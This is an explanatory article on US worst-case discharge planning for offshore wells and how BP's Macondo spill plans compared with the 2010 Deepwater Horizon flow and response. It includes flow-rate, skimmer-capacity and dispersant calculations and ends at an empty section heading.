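# Worst-case discharge planning for offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

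## Offshore drilling, spill law and the Macondo blowout

Worst-case discharge planning is the part of US oil spill law that requires a company to prepare for the largest spill its operations could cause. An offshore operator estimates the size of that spill, lists the equipment and contractors it would use to respond, and sends this oil spill response plan to a federal agency for approval. For an exploratory well, the worst case is a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas. Operators state its size in barrels (42 US gallons each) per day.

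In 1990, Congress created the duty to plan for a worst-case discharge. On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded over a BP well called Macondo, nearly 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. BP had an approved response plan for a larger daily flow than the one that occurred, but skimmers, the machines that lift floating oil off the water, collected only a few percent of the oil.

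### How a deepwater well holds back oil and gas

Operators drill an exploratory well to learn whether a formation contains oil or gas, and a production well to extract it. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes how crews drill in deep water. Fred Bartlit and his team wrote it when he was chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the spill.

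Rigs have to float in water more than a few hundred feet deep. The Deepwater Horizon was a semi-submersible platform that used satellite positioning and thrusters to stay above the well. A crew begins by sinking a steel pipe, typically three feet or more across, into the soft seabed. Then they drill below it, line the new hole with narrower steel pipe (casing), pump cement around the outside of the casing, and continue drilling with a smaller bit. Once the rock is firm enough, they lower a blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves, onto the wellhead. A wide pipe called a riser connects the preventer to the rig. Everything that goes into the well afterwards goes through the riser and the preventer.

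Drilling mud is the main barrier keeping oil and gas in the rock during drilling. It is a dense blend of fluids and minerals that the crew pumps down the drill pipe and back up around it. The pressure of the mud column at the bottom of the hole must stay above the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the rock, or oil and gas will flow into the well. It must also stay below the fracture pressure, at which the rock cracks and mud drains into it. As the hole deepens, the mud needed at the bottom eventually becomes heavy enough to crack the weaker rock higher up, so the crew stops drilling and sets another length of casing.

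Engineers express these pressures as fluid densities. Seawater corresponds to about 8.6 pounds per gallon, and many deepwater reservoirs exceed 12. Each pound per gallon adds roughly 0.052 pounds per square inch per foot of depth. Hart Energy's *LLOG Eyes Macondo Block Well* gives Macondo's depth as 5,577 meters, or about 18,300 feet. At the bottom of a column that tall, seawater would exert about 8,200 pounds per square inch and 12-pound mud about 11,400. The mud would hold back a reservoir with a pressure between those figures, but the reservoir would flow if the crew replaced all the mud with seawater.

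Drillers call an unwanted inflow a kick, and according to the National Academies, a kick can grow into a blowout if the crew does not control it properly. Time matters because gas expands as it rises. By Bartlit's figures, ten barrels at 5,000 feet can become more than a thousand at the surface. The crew normally responds by closing the preventer around the drill pipe and pumping in heavier mud. If that fails, they can fire the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the well. The preventer's rams take between 40 seconds and a minute to close.

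Deepwater wells are also unusually productive, which is why companies pay so much to drill them. A good shallow-water well yields a few thousand barrels a day, while deepwater wells commonly yield more than 10,000. In the early 1990s, Shell designed the platform for its Auger field to handle about 40,000 barrels a day, then had to raise its capacity above 100,000 even though fewer than half the intended wells had been drilled. Reservoirs like these can feed a very large blowout. According to commission text reproduced by the drilling contractors' association IADC, in 2010 the only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months.

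### Who plans, who pays and who commands

The duty to plan for a worst-case spill grew out of poor planning for the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft working paper by staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that six contingency plans already applied at the time, including one by Exxon and one by the local Coast Guard captain. The planners had underestimated how big a spill could be. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, and the resulting rules required planners to consider a worst case.

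Under the Act, the company that owns or operates the leaking ship or well is the "responsible party". It must plan for spills and arrange for equipment in advance, and after a spill it pays for the cleanup and for specified damages. The government approves the plans and directs the response. Congress gave the authority to direct the response to the President, who delegated it in October 1991 to the department that runs the Coast Guard. In coastal waters, a Coast Guard officer called the Federal On-Scene Coordinator makes the final decisions within a "unified command" that also includes the state and the company.

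Many people in 2010 thought BP was in charge of the response. Admiral Thad Allen, the National Incident Commander, complains in the US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that neither the public nor many officials understood the company's legal role. Allen sent BP 17 directives about stopping the flow, and the on-scene coordinator ordered many other actions, but Allen concedes that BP and its contractors carried out many of these orders without direct government supervision. State and local officials were used to hurricanes, which are handled differently. The *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), written by a mostly Coast Guard team, explains that the states lead after a natural disaster and the federal government pays most of the bill, whereas after an oil spill the federal government leads and the company pays.

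So the officer in command depends heavily on equipment and crews that the company arranged in advance. Companies rarely keep all of this themselves. They contract with spill removal organizations, which hold skimmers, vessels, boom (floating barrier) and trained crews ready for many clients at once. BP's main contractors in the Gulf were the Marine Spill Response Corporation and the National Response Corporation.

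### The layers of plans

By 2010 a spill from a well in the Gulf of Mexico fell under several plans at once.

| Plan | What it covered | Who wrote it | Who issued or approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Contingency Plan | The whole country | Environmental Protection Agency | The same agency, as a federal regulation |
| Regional contingency plan | A group of states | Regional Response Team of federal and state agencies | The team itself |
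| Area contingency plan | One Coast Guard captain's stretch of coast | Area Committee of federal, state and local officials | Coast Guard |
| Oil spill response plan | All of one company's facilities in the region | The company | Minerals Management Service |

The national plan came first, in 1968, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 37 million gallons of oil off England. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1994 revision, written to carry out the Oil Pollution Act, added area plans. The Coast Guard and its partners combined the plans for the Gulf coast's nine areas into the "One Gulf Plan".

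A different agency, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), oversaw company-level planning. It sold the offshore leases, collected revenue from them and regulated the drilling, so its interest in revenue conflicted with its responsibility for safety. In a notice to operators, the Minerals Management Service (2002) explained that a regional response plan could cover many facilities or leases belonging to one owner and its affiliates, as long as they were all in the same MMS region. BP could therefore write a single plan for the whole Gulf.

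In practice the layers of planning were barely connected. The US Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011), by a team of federal and state officials under retired vice admiral Roger Rufe, found that area plans for coasts with offshore drilling left out the worst-case discharges from the wells, and called the omission unacceptable. Some sections of area plans still read "To Be Developed" more than a decade after the work began. A Coast Guard officer could thus take command of the response to a blowout with an area plan that had never considered one, and would have to rely on the company's plan for the scenario and the equipment list. Yet the review also found that BP's approved plan for Macondo met the government's standards for response capability.

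### BP's two filings for Macondo

An operator also needed an exploration plan to drill a particular exploratory well. Unredacted's *The Deepwater Horizon* (2010) drew attention to BP's plan within weeks of the explosion. The MMS received BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) on February 23, 2009 and approved it on April 6. BP proposed two wells in 4,992 feet of water, each to take 100 days. It named the Marianas, a different Transocean rig from the Deepwater Horizon, and reserved the right to substitute another. BP was careless in parts of the filing, giving the distance to the nearest land as 48 miles in one place, 49 in another and about 190 in a third.

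BP wrote that it did not need a site-specific spill response plan for this well because the site lay in the Gulf's Central Planning Area, and it relied on its regional plan. It also did not describe how a blowout there might unfold. Operators generally had to provide such a description, but the Associated Press (2010) reported that a 2008 MMS notice exempted some Gulf projects, and the MMS said BP's project met the conditions.

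Any preparation for a blowout at Macondo therefore had to be in the regional plan, which BP first issued in December 2000. The exploration plan cites a version that the MMS approved on November 14, 2008, but BP had replaced that version by the time of the explosion. The replacement, BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), was dated June 30, 2009 and due for its next review two years later. Its pages carry the copyright of The Response Group, a Houston firm that BP also relied on to predict where spilled oil would drift. According to the Associated Press' *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed*, the regional plan was 582 pages long and the plan for the Macondo site was 52.

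### The blowout and the spill

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well for a time, a step called temporary abandonment. Halliburton, BP's cementing contractor, had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to seal off the oil and gas, but the seal failed. BP's procedure, which it settled only at the last minute, then called for the crew to "underbalance" the well, reducing the pressure inside it below that of the reservoir, before installing another barrier.

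A pressure test on April 20 clearly showed oil and gas leaking into the well, but the BP supervisors on the rig misread it, partly because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced members of the Transocean crew. The crew missed more signs during the final hour. Bartlit's team concluded that oil and gas had already passed the blowout preventer and were rushing up the riser by the time the crew activated it. The explosion that evening killed eleven men, and the rig later sank.

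The first estimates of the flow were far too low. BP's figure of 1,000 barrels a day stood until April 28, when scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration estimated the flow at 5,000. The next day the government declared a Spill of National Significance, the first in US history, and on April 30 it named Allen to lead the national response. Coast Guard responders later told the commission's staff that they had assumed the worst all along and would have fought the oil the same way if they had known the true rate. The staff were less sure, and thought that with a better estimate, people and equipment might have reached the Gulf sooner.

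BP tried several ways to close the well before a cap stopped the flow on July 15. It permanently sealed the well on September 19. The usual figure of 87 days of flow includes both the day of the explosion and the day of the capping, although Allen's report dates the continuous discharge from April 22. On its busiest day, the response involved more than 47,000 people and 6,000 vessels.

The government estimated that the well released 4.9 million barrels, an average of about 56,000 a day. In 2015 a federal court adopted a lower total, which Hart Energy reports as more than 3 million barrels. That total still averages over 34,000 barrels a day, more than thirty times BP's first estimate.

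## How the worst-case discharge was defined and calculated

According to the US Coast Guard review team, the law defined an offshore facility's worst case, for which planners had to prepare, as "the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions". The MMS translated that definition into a volume in barrels in Part 254 of its regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* (2006). A floating rig counted as a facility while it was drilling, so these rules covered the Deepwater Horizon's work at Macondo.

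Adverse weather meant fog, wind, currents and rough seas that make cleanup difficult, but not hurricanes, in which responders could not work safely. The operator had to show how it would contain and recover the oil "to the maximum extent practicable", which the rules defined as within the limits of available technology and of the people doing the work. It therefore had to plan for the whole worst-case discharge but did not have to promise to recover all of it.

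### The MMS formula

The calculation depended on the kind of facility:

- **Production platform:** the capacity of all oil tanks and flow lines, plus the oil that would leak from a broken pipeline, plus one day's flow from an uncontrolled blowout of the best well.
- **Exploratory or development drilling:** one day's flow from an uncontrolled blowout.
- **Pipeline:** the time needed to detect a leak and shut the line, multiplied by the highest flow rate of the past year, plus the oil that would drain out afterwards.

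For a producing well, the operator had to consider the reservoir, the sizes of the pipes in the well, and its past production and pressure. An exploratory well has no production history, so its operator had to use what it knew about the reservoir, or pick similar reservoirs nearby and explain the choice. The MMS had used the same wording for drilling since at least 1997, when it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario*.

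A separate rule required the operator of any drilling or production facility to show how it would cope with the initial spill volume on arrival and then "support operations for a blowout lasting 30 days". The operator still calculated and reported its worst-case discharge as a single day's flow, not a 30-day total.

### BP's three scenarios

Appendix H of BP's regional plan contains three worst-case scenarios: one within ten miles of shore, one farther out, and one for an exploratory well.

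The nearshore scenario was a broken pipeline 9.5 miles from the coast. BP ran two models, whose results were within 15 percent of each other, and used the higher result of 28,033 barrels.

The second scenario was Thunder Horse, a production platform 68 miles from shore. BP added up its parts as follows:

| Part of the Thunder Horse scenario | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Oil tanks | 21,400 |
| Flow lines | 2,000 |
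| Pipeline break | 13,000 |
| One day's flow from the best well | 141,000 |
| **Worst-case discharge** | **177,400** |

BP misstates the rule in the appendix. Its summary of the formula describes the last item as the daily volume from the best well "flowing for 30 days". Taken literally, that would be 30 times 141,000 barrels, bringing the total to nearly 4.3 million. In its calculation, BP correctly counted only one day.

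The third scenario was a planned exploratory well, Living Color, 33 miles from shore in Mississippi Canyon block 462. Macondo was in block 252 of the same area. BP expected a blowout at Living Color to release 250,000 barrels a day, about as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled in total. This was the largest figure in the plan, and BP used it as the worst case for every exploratory well the plan covered.

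### From a reservoir to a flow rate

Engineers commonly estimate the flow into a well by multiplying two quantities. The productivity index is the number of barrels a day that the rock delivers for each pound per square inch of pressure difference. The pressure difference is the pressure in the reservoir minus the pressure at the bottom of the flowing well:

*flow = productivity index × (reservoir pressure − pressure at the bottom of the well)*

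The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each foot of oil-bearing rock delivers 0.5 barrels a day for each pound per square inch of pressure difference between the reservoir and the bottom of the well. If the layer is 100 feet thick, the productivity index is 50 barrels a day per pound per square inch. If the reservoir pressure is 11,400 pounds per square inch and the pressure at the bottom of the flowing well is 6,400, the difference is 5,000, and the well flows at 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 barrels a day.

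The result depends heavily on things that nobody knows before drilling. If the layer turns out to be 50 feet thick, the flow at the same pressures is 125,000 barrels a day. The pressure at the bottom of the well matters just as much. It has to lift the column of oil and gas, overcome friction, and push against the seawater at the wellhead. Faster flow causes more friction, so engineers look for the rate at which the reservoir's supply matches what the well can carry. That rate is highest in a wide, empty hole. If drill pipe, debris or a half-closed blowout preventer raised the bottom pressure in the example to 8,900, the flow would again fall to 125,000 barrels a day. The formula is a simplification, because its straight-line relationship between pressure and flow breaks down once the pressure is low enough for gas to bubble out of the oil in the rock.

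BP explained the 250,000 barrels in one sentence, citing the "anticipated reservoir thickness" and the historical productivity index of Miocene reservoirs (rocks roughly 5 to 23 million years old). BP added that its calculations used formulas defined by MMS regulations, but those regulations listed what operators should consider and contained no equation for the flow from a well.

They also required operators to provide their assumptions and supporting calculations. The US Coast Guard team found that the plan contained neither the variables nor the method used to calculate the 250,000 barrels, so a reader could not have checked the figure. BP had worked it out itself and passed it to the consultants who wrote the plan. BP's reservoir engineers and a modeling team reviewed the plan before it went to the MMS, so the figure may well have come from careful work.

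### A rate, a volume and a duration

The term "worst-case discharge" covered both tanker spills and well blowouts, which made it easy to overlook how they differ. A tanker can spill no more than it carries, so its worst case is a volume, but the total from a blowout depends on the daily flow rate and how long the well flows.

The summary of BP's scenario for the exploratory well gives 250,000 barrels of crude oil per day, but the table below it lists the same 250,000 in a column headed "Barrels" as the "total worst case discharge". At the daily rate, the well would produce 7.5 million barrels over the 30 days that the rules required BP to discuss.

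BP built the response part of the scenario around one day's oil. Its equipment tables list what it would use to handle "an initial spill of 250,000 bbls". BP assumes that 5 percent of the oil would evaporate or disperse within 12 hours, leaving 237,500 barrels on the water. According to the Coast Guard team, the plan listed the same amount of offshore storage, in addition to the tanks on the skimming vessels. This match suggests that the planners sized the storage to hold a single day's spill.

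The narrative contains little about the other 29 days. It gives the chance of oil reaching each stretch of coast within 3, 10 and 30 days and estimates how many flights two dispersant aircraft could make "on each subsequent day". It does not explain how crews would keep working for a month or where vessels would unload once their tanks were full.

Sizing skimmers to a daily rate is reasonable, because skimmers that can collect each day's oil can in principle keep up for as long as the well flows. But the need for storage, crews, boom and spare parts grows the longer the release lasts. The Coast Guard team concluded that planning for Macondo had not adequately addressed a prolonged release.

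Other plans defined the worst case differently. The area plan for southeast Louisiana used a spill of a million barrels from a loaded tanker hitting an offshore structure. It also included a blowout of 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. Hart Energy reports a later estimate of 2.23 million barrels over 109 days for a well that the company LLOG planned beside Macondo. That is about 20,000 barrels a day, less than a tenth of BP's rate for Living Color, but the total is nearly nine times the 250,000 barrels that BP entered. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of the agencies that replaced the MMS, still defines the worst case for drilling as a daily rate in its *Worst Case Discharge Determination*, though its staff now check operators' calculations.

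### Planned flow and actual flow

BP's exploration plan for Macondo put the flow from an uncontrolled blowout at 162,000 barrels a day, again without supporting calculations. Because this was below the 250,000 in the regional plan, BP did not have to change its response arrangements before drilling.

The best measurements of the actual flow were made as the cap closed in July 2010. Teams from three Energy Department laboratories used the changing pressure to calculate the flow rate. They estimated 62,000 barrels a day at the start of the spill and 53,000 just before the capping, each plus or minus 10 percent. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, compared the different methods and settled on about 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day.

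| | Barrels a day | Days | Total barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional plan, exploratory well | 250,000 | 30 | 7.5 million |
| Exploration plan, Macondo | 162,000 | 30 | 4.9 million |
| Actual flow, government estimate | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | 87 | 4.9 million |
| Actual flow, federal court | about 34,000 or more on average | 87 | more than 3 million |

The totals for the two plans are simply the daily rate multiplied by the 30 days in the regulations. BP did not state them.

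BP planned for about four times the actual flow, and its figure for Macondo was more than two and a half times the actual flow. BP disputed the government's flow estimate as too high, and using the court's lower total would widen the gap. An underestimate of the flow in the plan therefore cannot explain why the response failed. On paper, BP's contractors could skim almost twice the flow it had planned for, and the Coast Guard team wrote that under optimal conditions skimming alone should have been more than adequate.

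Comparing BP's worst-case estimate of 162,000 barrels a day with the actual flow is a little unfair to its estimators. A worst-case discharge assumes an open, unobstructed hole, while the actual oil flowed through a damaged blowout preventer and, until June, a bent riser. Government scientists later modeled the worst case for Macondo from the properties of its reservoir and got 118,000 barrels a day, declining as the reservoir emptied. BP's estimate was a bit more than a third higher than that.

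That is a modest error for a well nobody had drilled. Even after the spill, with industry data available, estimates from models based on the reservoir and the flow path varied widely, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*.

The plans underestimated how long a spill could last. They assumed thirty days, which was optimistic because a relief well takes months. At BP's worst-case rate for Macondo, thirty days would have released almost exactly the government's total for the actual spill, which lasted nearly three times as long. The Coast Guard team found that the spill's duration strained resources more than any of the plans had contemplated.

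### The first estimates in 2010

Existing plans covered discharges of 162,000 and 250,000 barrels a day, but the first public estimates were much smaller. On April 23, the day after the rig sank, Rear Admiral Mary Landry, then the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, announced that no oil was coming from the well or the riser. BP's underwater robots had examined the wellhead but not yet the riser. Within a day they found two leaks in the riser, and the Coast Guard and BP announced a flow of up to 1,000 barrels a day. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff working paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces this estimate to BP and says that staff found no documentation for it. The Coast Guard team regarded its source as disputed.

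The 5,000 figure came from a one-page document that a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) emailed, unasked, to Landry's scientific adviser on April 26. The scientist had watched video of the oil leaving the broken end of the riser and assumed that the opening was 40 centimeters across, the plume was moving at 15 centimeters a second, and half of the plume was oil.

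An opening that wide has an area of about 0.126 square meters. At 15 centimeters a second, about 1,630 cubic meters of oil and gas flow through it in a day, or 10,200 barrels, of which 5,100 are oil. But the scientist thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimeters a second, which gives 2,400 to 10,200 barrels of oil a day. The calculation also left out the second leak, at a kink in the riser.

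The scientist called the 5,000-barrel figure very rough and wanted to warn officials that the flow was several times larger than 1,000 barrels a day. Landry told reporters on April 28 that it could be "as much as 5,000 barrels", which made a rough central guess sound like an upper limit. The figure remained the official estimate for a month.

Outside scientists made better estimates with less information. On May 1, Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, estimated the flow at 26,500 barrels a day from a Coast Guard map of the slick's size and color. On May 12, BP released a 30-second video of the leak at the end of the riser. Within 24 hours, Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, had tracked the plume's billows from frame to frame and calculated a flow of about 72,000 barrels a day of oil and gas, or 36,000 of oil if half was gas. BP responded that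 there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. A week later, using video of the second leak, Wereley raised his estimate to about 50,000 barrels of oil a day, close to the final estimate.

Admiral Allen set up a Flow Rate Technical Group in May, and Wereley joined it. The official estimate then climbed in steps:

| Date announced | Barrels of oil a day | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | up to 1,000 | Undocumented |
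| April 28 | 5,000 | One scientist's reading of video |
| May 27 | 12,000–19,000 | Video, aerial images and oil captured by a tube in the riser |
| June 10 | 20,000–40,000 | Better video |
| June 15 | 35,000–60,000 | Video, sound measurements and a pressure sensor above the well |
| August 2 | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure as the cap closed |

On May 27, the government presented the overlap between the teams' results as a range for the actual flow, but the team working from video had produced only minimum figures because it thought the footage too poor for a reliable maximum. A few members of that team had maximum estimates above 50,000, which the team did not publish.

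### What responders did with the planned figures

Soon after the explosion, Coast Guard personnel asked the MMS and BP for Macondo's worst-case discharge, and both gave the planned figure of 162,000 barrels a day. The number appears in some of the earliest daily plans for the response, but one high-level official told the commission's staff that the Coast Guard did not find it credible.

On April 23 the Coast Guard and NOAA received a new worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels per day, which someone wrote on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle war room. The staff could not find out who had calculated it or how. By early May BP had lowered its worst-case estimate to 60,000 barrels per day.

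Officials insisted that they were working from these larger numbers. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing from BP* (2010) reports that Marcia McNutt, who led the flow rate group, said the government had based its deployments on a catastrophic scenario from the first day. But the government did not publish the scenario. Commission staff heard that NOAA had asked to release some of its long-term worst-case models and that the White House budget office had refused. The public had only the official estimate of 5,000 barrels and officials' assurance that the response did not depend on it.

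The assurance that low flow estimates had not harmed the response may have been true for work on the surface. The Coast Guard team and the commission's staff both heard it from people who had run the response and had an interest in giving it. Still, the worst-case figures circulating in late April were at least as large as the real flow, and the commission's staff found too little evidence to conclude that the low estimates had harmed the cleanup.

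At the wellhead the low numbers probably mattered more. The Coast Guard team identified three activities that they may have affected:

- **Dispersant:** Crews injected chemicals into the escaping oil to break it into droplets, aiming for one part dispersant to 20 parts oil. They typically pumped 8 to 10 gallons a minute, which suited a flow of about 6,200 barrels a day. At 60,000 barrels they would have needed nearly 90 gallons a minute, although the Environmental Protection Agency might not have allowed so much.
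- **Collection:** On June 9, BP proposed systems that could capture 20,000 to 28,000 barrels a day by the middle of the month, relying on the official estimate of 12,000 to 19,000. The estimate rose the next day, and the Coast Guard told BP to find more capacity.
- **Top kill:** In late May, BP tried to force the oil back down the well by pumping in heavy mud. Engineers involved believed that this would fail if the flow was above 13,000 barrels a day. The official figure when they began was 5,000.

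The reviewers concluded that responders should have used the worst-case rate in BP's regional plan for their first decisions, including how to contain the well, and that failing to do so had hurt decision-making. This seems to conflict with the denials they had collected, but both could be true if the failure mostly hurt decisions about work on the seabed. The 250,000 figure probably would not have helped much with those decisions, because it was for a different well and the Coast Guard already distrusted the lower number for Macondo.

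The Coast Guard team found that the media, the public, and state and local officials widely misunderstood the meaning and origin of the term "worst-case discharge". More surprisingly, so did spill management teams, the contractors' crews and even members of the unified command. This confusion resulted in "disjointed communication" about how large the flow could have been.

In May, people discussing the worst case could have meant any of three BP figures. An internal document that BP gave to congressional investigators that month put the expected flow at 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day, with a theoretical maximum of 60,000 for the well as it stood and about 100,000 if the blowout preventer and wellhead came off. BP gave Congress the 60,000 figure on May 4. The plan BP had filed before drilling gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day.

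## Oil recovery capacity on paper and in the 2010 response

On paper, BP's skimmers could collect almost twice the flow the company had planned for. In the 2010 response, those skimmers and many more from elsewhere recovered about 3 percent of the oil. Much of the difference arose because US rules based a skimmer's capacity on what its pump could move, without accounting for how much oil would reach the pump.

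### From a pump rating to a recovery capacity

In a weir skimmer, the top layer of the water spills over a lip set just below the surface and into a sump. A belt skimmer drags a moving belt through the slick, and a scraper takes off the oil that sticks to it. Oil at sea spreads too thin for either device to collect much on its own, so vessels tow boom in a V or U shape to funnel the slick toward the skimmer. A pump sends the collected liquid, usually a mixture of oil and water, into the vessel's tanks. When the tanks are full, the crew has to stop skimming or transfer the load to a barge.

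How much oil a skimmer recovers therefore depends on what the boom gathers, how much of that the skimmer picks up, how fast the pump runs and how much room is left in the tanks. The regulatory formula used only the pump. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities* (2011), an operator takes the manufacturer's rated throughput over 24 hours and multiplies it by 20 percent:

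*effective daily recovery capacity = rated barrels per hour × 24 × 0.20*

A skimmer with a pump rated at 1,000 barrels an hour could move 24,000 barrels in a day. Under the rule, its recovery capacity is a fifth of that, or 4,800 barrels a day.

The 20 percent factor is supposed to allow for darkness, waves, temperature, and oil that is thick or has mixed with water into an emulsion. The discount looks harsh, because a skimmer working only 12 hours a day would reach its credited capacity by running at 40 percent of its rating. An operator who wanted a different factor had to submit evidence from real spills or tests, but could use the standard 20 percent without any.

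The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's research summary, *Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC) Project*, describes the calculation as a de-rating of the pump's "nameplate capacity", the figure the manufacturer supplies. Experts did not agree on what the result represented. The rule presents it as a capacity already reduced for bad conditions, but the Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010), by the government and outside scientists who worked out where the Macondo oil went, defines it as what a skimmer could recover in daylight under ideal conditions.

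### How much oil reaches the skimmer

The encounter rate is the amount of floating oil that a skimming system meets in an hour:

*encounter rate = width of the swath × speed × thickness of the slick*

Suppose the skimmer in the example works behind boom that sweeps a path 30 meters wide, moving at one knot (1,852 meters an hour) through oil 0.1 millimeters thick. In an hour it meets 30 × 1,852 × 0.0001 = 5.6 cubic meters of oil, or about 35 barrels, which its pump could move in two minutes.

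If the skimmer ran around the clock, it would encounter about 840 barrels a day. In 12 hours of daylight it would encounter 420, less than a tenth of the 4,800 that the rule credits. A pump twice as large would double the credit to 9,600 barrels but leave the encounter rate unchanged. Towing faster does not help much either, because oil begins to escape under ordinary boom at around one knot.

The thickness of the slick makes the most difference:

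| Thickness | Oil met in an hour (barrels) | Oil met in 12 hours (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 mm | 9 | 105 |
| 0.1 mm | 35 | 420 |
| 1 mm | 350 | 4,200 |
| 2.5 mm | 870 | 10,500 |

The regulatory figure for this skimmer would be about right in a slick just over 1 millimeter thick. Free-floating oil is usually about a tenth of a millimeter thick or less, according to the Federal Interagency Solutions Group. When the company Ocean Imaging mapped the oil directly above the Macondo leak in May 2010, its category for the thickest fresh oil began at 0.09 millimeters. But crews burning oil at sea concluded that some of the slicks they collected must have been 2.5 to 5 millimeters thick.

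The "Quick Guide" that opens BP's plan includes a table for estimating the size of a spill from the air. BP's table lists light oils as 0.0001 to 0.001 inches thick. The upper end is about 0.025 millimeters, which corresponds to the first row of the table above. The planners could have combined those figures with the width and speed of each skimming system, but the rule did not require it.

Even the encounter rate is an upper limit on recovery, because some of the oil a system encounters slips past it. A nameplate rating also does not reflect how recovery varies with slick thickness. In later tests for BSEE, researchers measured each skimmer's best recovery rate in slicks of four thicknesses.

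### BP's skimmers and tanks

For each of its three worst-case scenarios, BP gave a combined "derated recovery rate" (the pump ratings after the discount) and the accompanying temporary storage. It also used a computer model, ADIOS, to estimate how much oil would evaporate or disperse naturally in the first 12 hours.

| | Nearshore pipeline | Thunder Horse | Exploratory well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case discharge (barrels) | 28,033 | 177,400 | 250,000 |
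| Left on the water after 12 hours (barrels) | 21,025 | 150,790 | 237,500 |
| Recovery capacity (barrels a day) | 81,877 | 339,207 | 491,721 |
| Storage (barrels) | 97,864 | 278,030 | 299,066 |
| Time to fill the storage at that rate | 29 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours |

The last row is the storage divided by the recovery rate. In the exploratory-well scenario, skimmers working at the listed rate would have filled every tank and barge in about 15 hours. They could have kept going only if crews emptied the tanks as fast as the skimmers filled them.

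Water makes the storage problem worse. BP's guide notes that "mousse", the thick orange emulsion that weathered crude forms, may contain only 30 percent oil. If the stored liquid were half oil, the tanks would hold about 150,000 barrels of oil. If it were one-fifth oil, as the Federal Interagency Solutions Group assumed for the 2010 spill, the tanks would hold about 60,000, or less than six hours of the planned flow. Many skimming vessels can drain water back into the sea, but this works poorly on an emulsion because the oil and water do not readily separate.

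The recovery rate of 491,721 barrels a day also looks odd because, in oil 0.1 millimeters thick, the skimmers would have had to sweep about 780 square kilometers of new sea every day. The US Coast Guard review team counted 69 skimming systems that BP's contractors kept in warehouses from Texas to Florida. If each one matched the example above and worked 12 hours a day, they would have encountered about 29,000 barrels of oil a day, 6 percent of BP's figure.

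That comparison overstates how much oil the 69 systems could recover near the well, because many were rated only for sheltered water near the shore and crews could not use them there. It also understates what skimmers can recover if they stay in thick, fresh oil, which can be much more than in the example. But no plausible adjustment for thickness alone produces half a million barrels a day from a slick that has already spread.

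### Checking the dispersant figures

BP also planned to spray dispersant from aircraft. It assumed that each gallon would treat 20 gallons of oil and that the treatment would be 90 percent effective, so a gallon would disperse 18 gallons.

| Aircraft | Gallons per flight | Flights per day | Oil dispersed per day, by BP's estimate (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-3 and DC-4 | 1,200 and 2,000 | 4 to 5 each | 5,486–6,857 |
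| BE-90 and C-130A, first day | 300 and 3,250 | 3 to 4, and 1 | 1,778–1,907 |
| BE-90 and C-130A, later days | 300 and 3,250 | 4 to 5 each | 6,080–7,600 |

For the first row, four flights by each plane carry 4 × 3,200 = 12,800 gallons. Multiplying by 18 and dividing by 42 gallons per barrel gives 5,486 barrels, which matches. But the text for the pipeline and Thunder Horse scenarios lists a DC-3 load of 1,000 gallons, which would yield only 5,143 to 6,429 barrels. The text for the exploratory well uses 1,200 gallons but omits the DC-4 and attributes loads of "1,200 gallons to 2,000 gallons" to the DC-3 alone. BP evidently calculated the result once and copied it into all three scenarios. These errors change the answer by only 6 or 7 percent.

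The four aircraft together would disperse about 7,300 to 8,800 barrels on the first day and 11,600 to 14,500 on each later day, or 3 to 6 percent of a 250,000-barrel daily flow. BP gave no figure in the scenario's text for burning oil at sea, so by its own figures the response depended almost entirely on skimmers.

At Macondo's actual flow of roughly 60,000 barrels a day, the same aircraft could in theory have dispersed about a fifth of the oil, but they sprayed less than planned. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group recorded 25,505 barrels (about 1.07 million gallons) of dispersant applied to the surface. That averages around 13,000 gallons a day between the first flight on April 25 and the capping in mid-July, compared with the 27,000 to 33,750 gallons a day in BP's schedule for later days.

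The dispersant probably also worked less well than BP assumed. The scientists expected each barrel of dispersant sprayed on the surface to disperse 10 barrels of oil, with a range of 5 to 20. BP assumed 18, near the top of that range. The equations in the scientists' appendix, as printed, give only 2. Surface spraying would have dispersed about 9 percent of the spilled oil at a ratio of 18, 5 percent at 10 and 1 percent at 2.

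### Skimming during the spill

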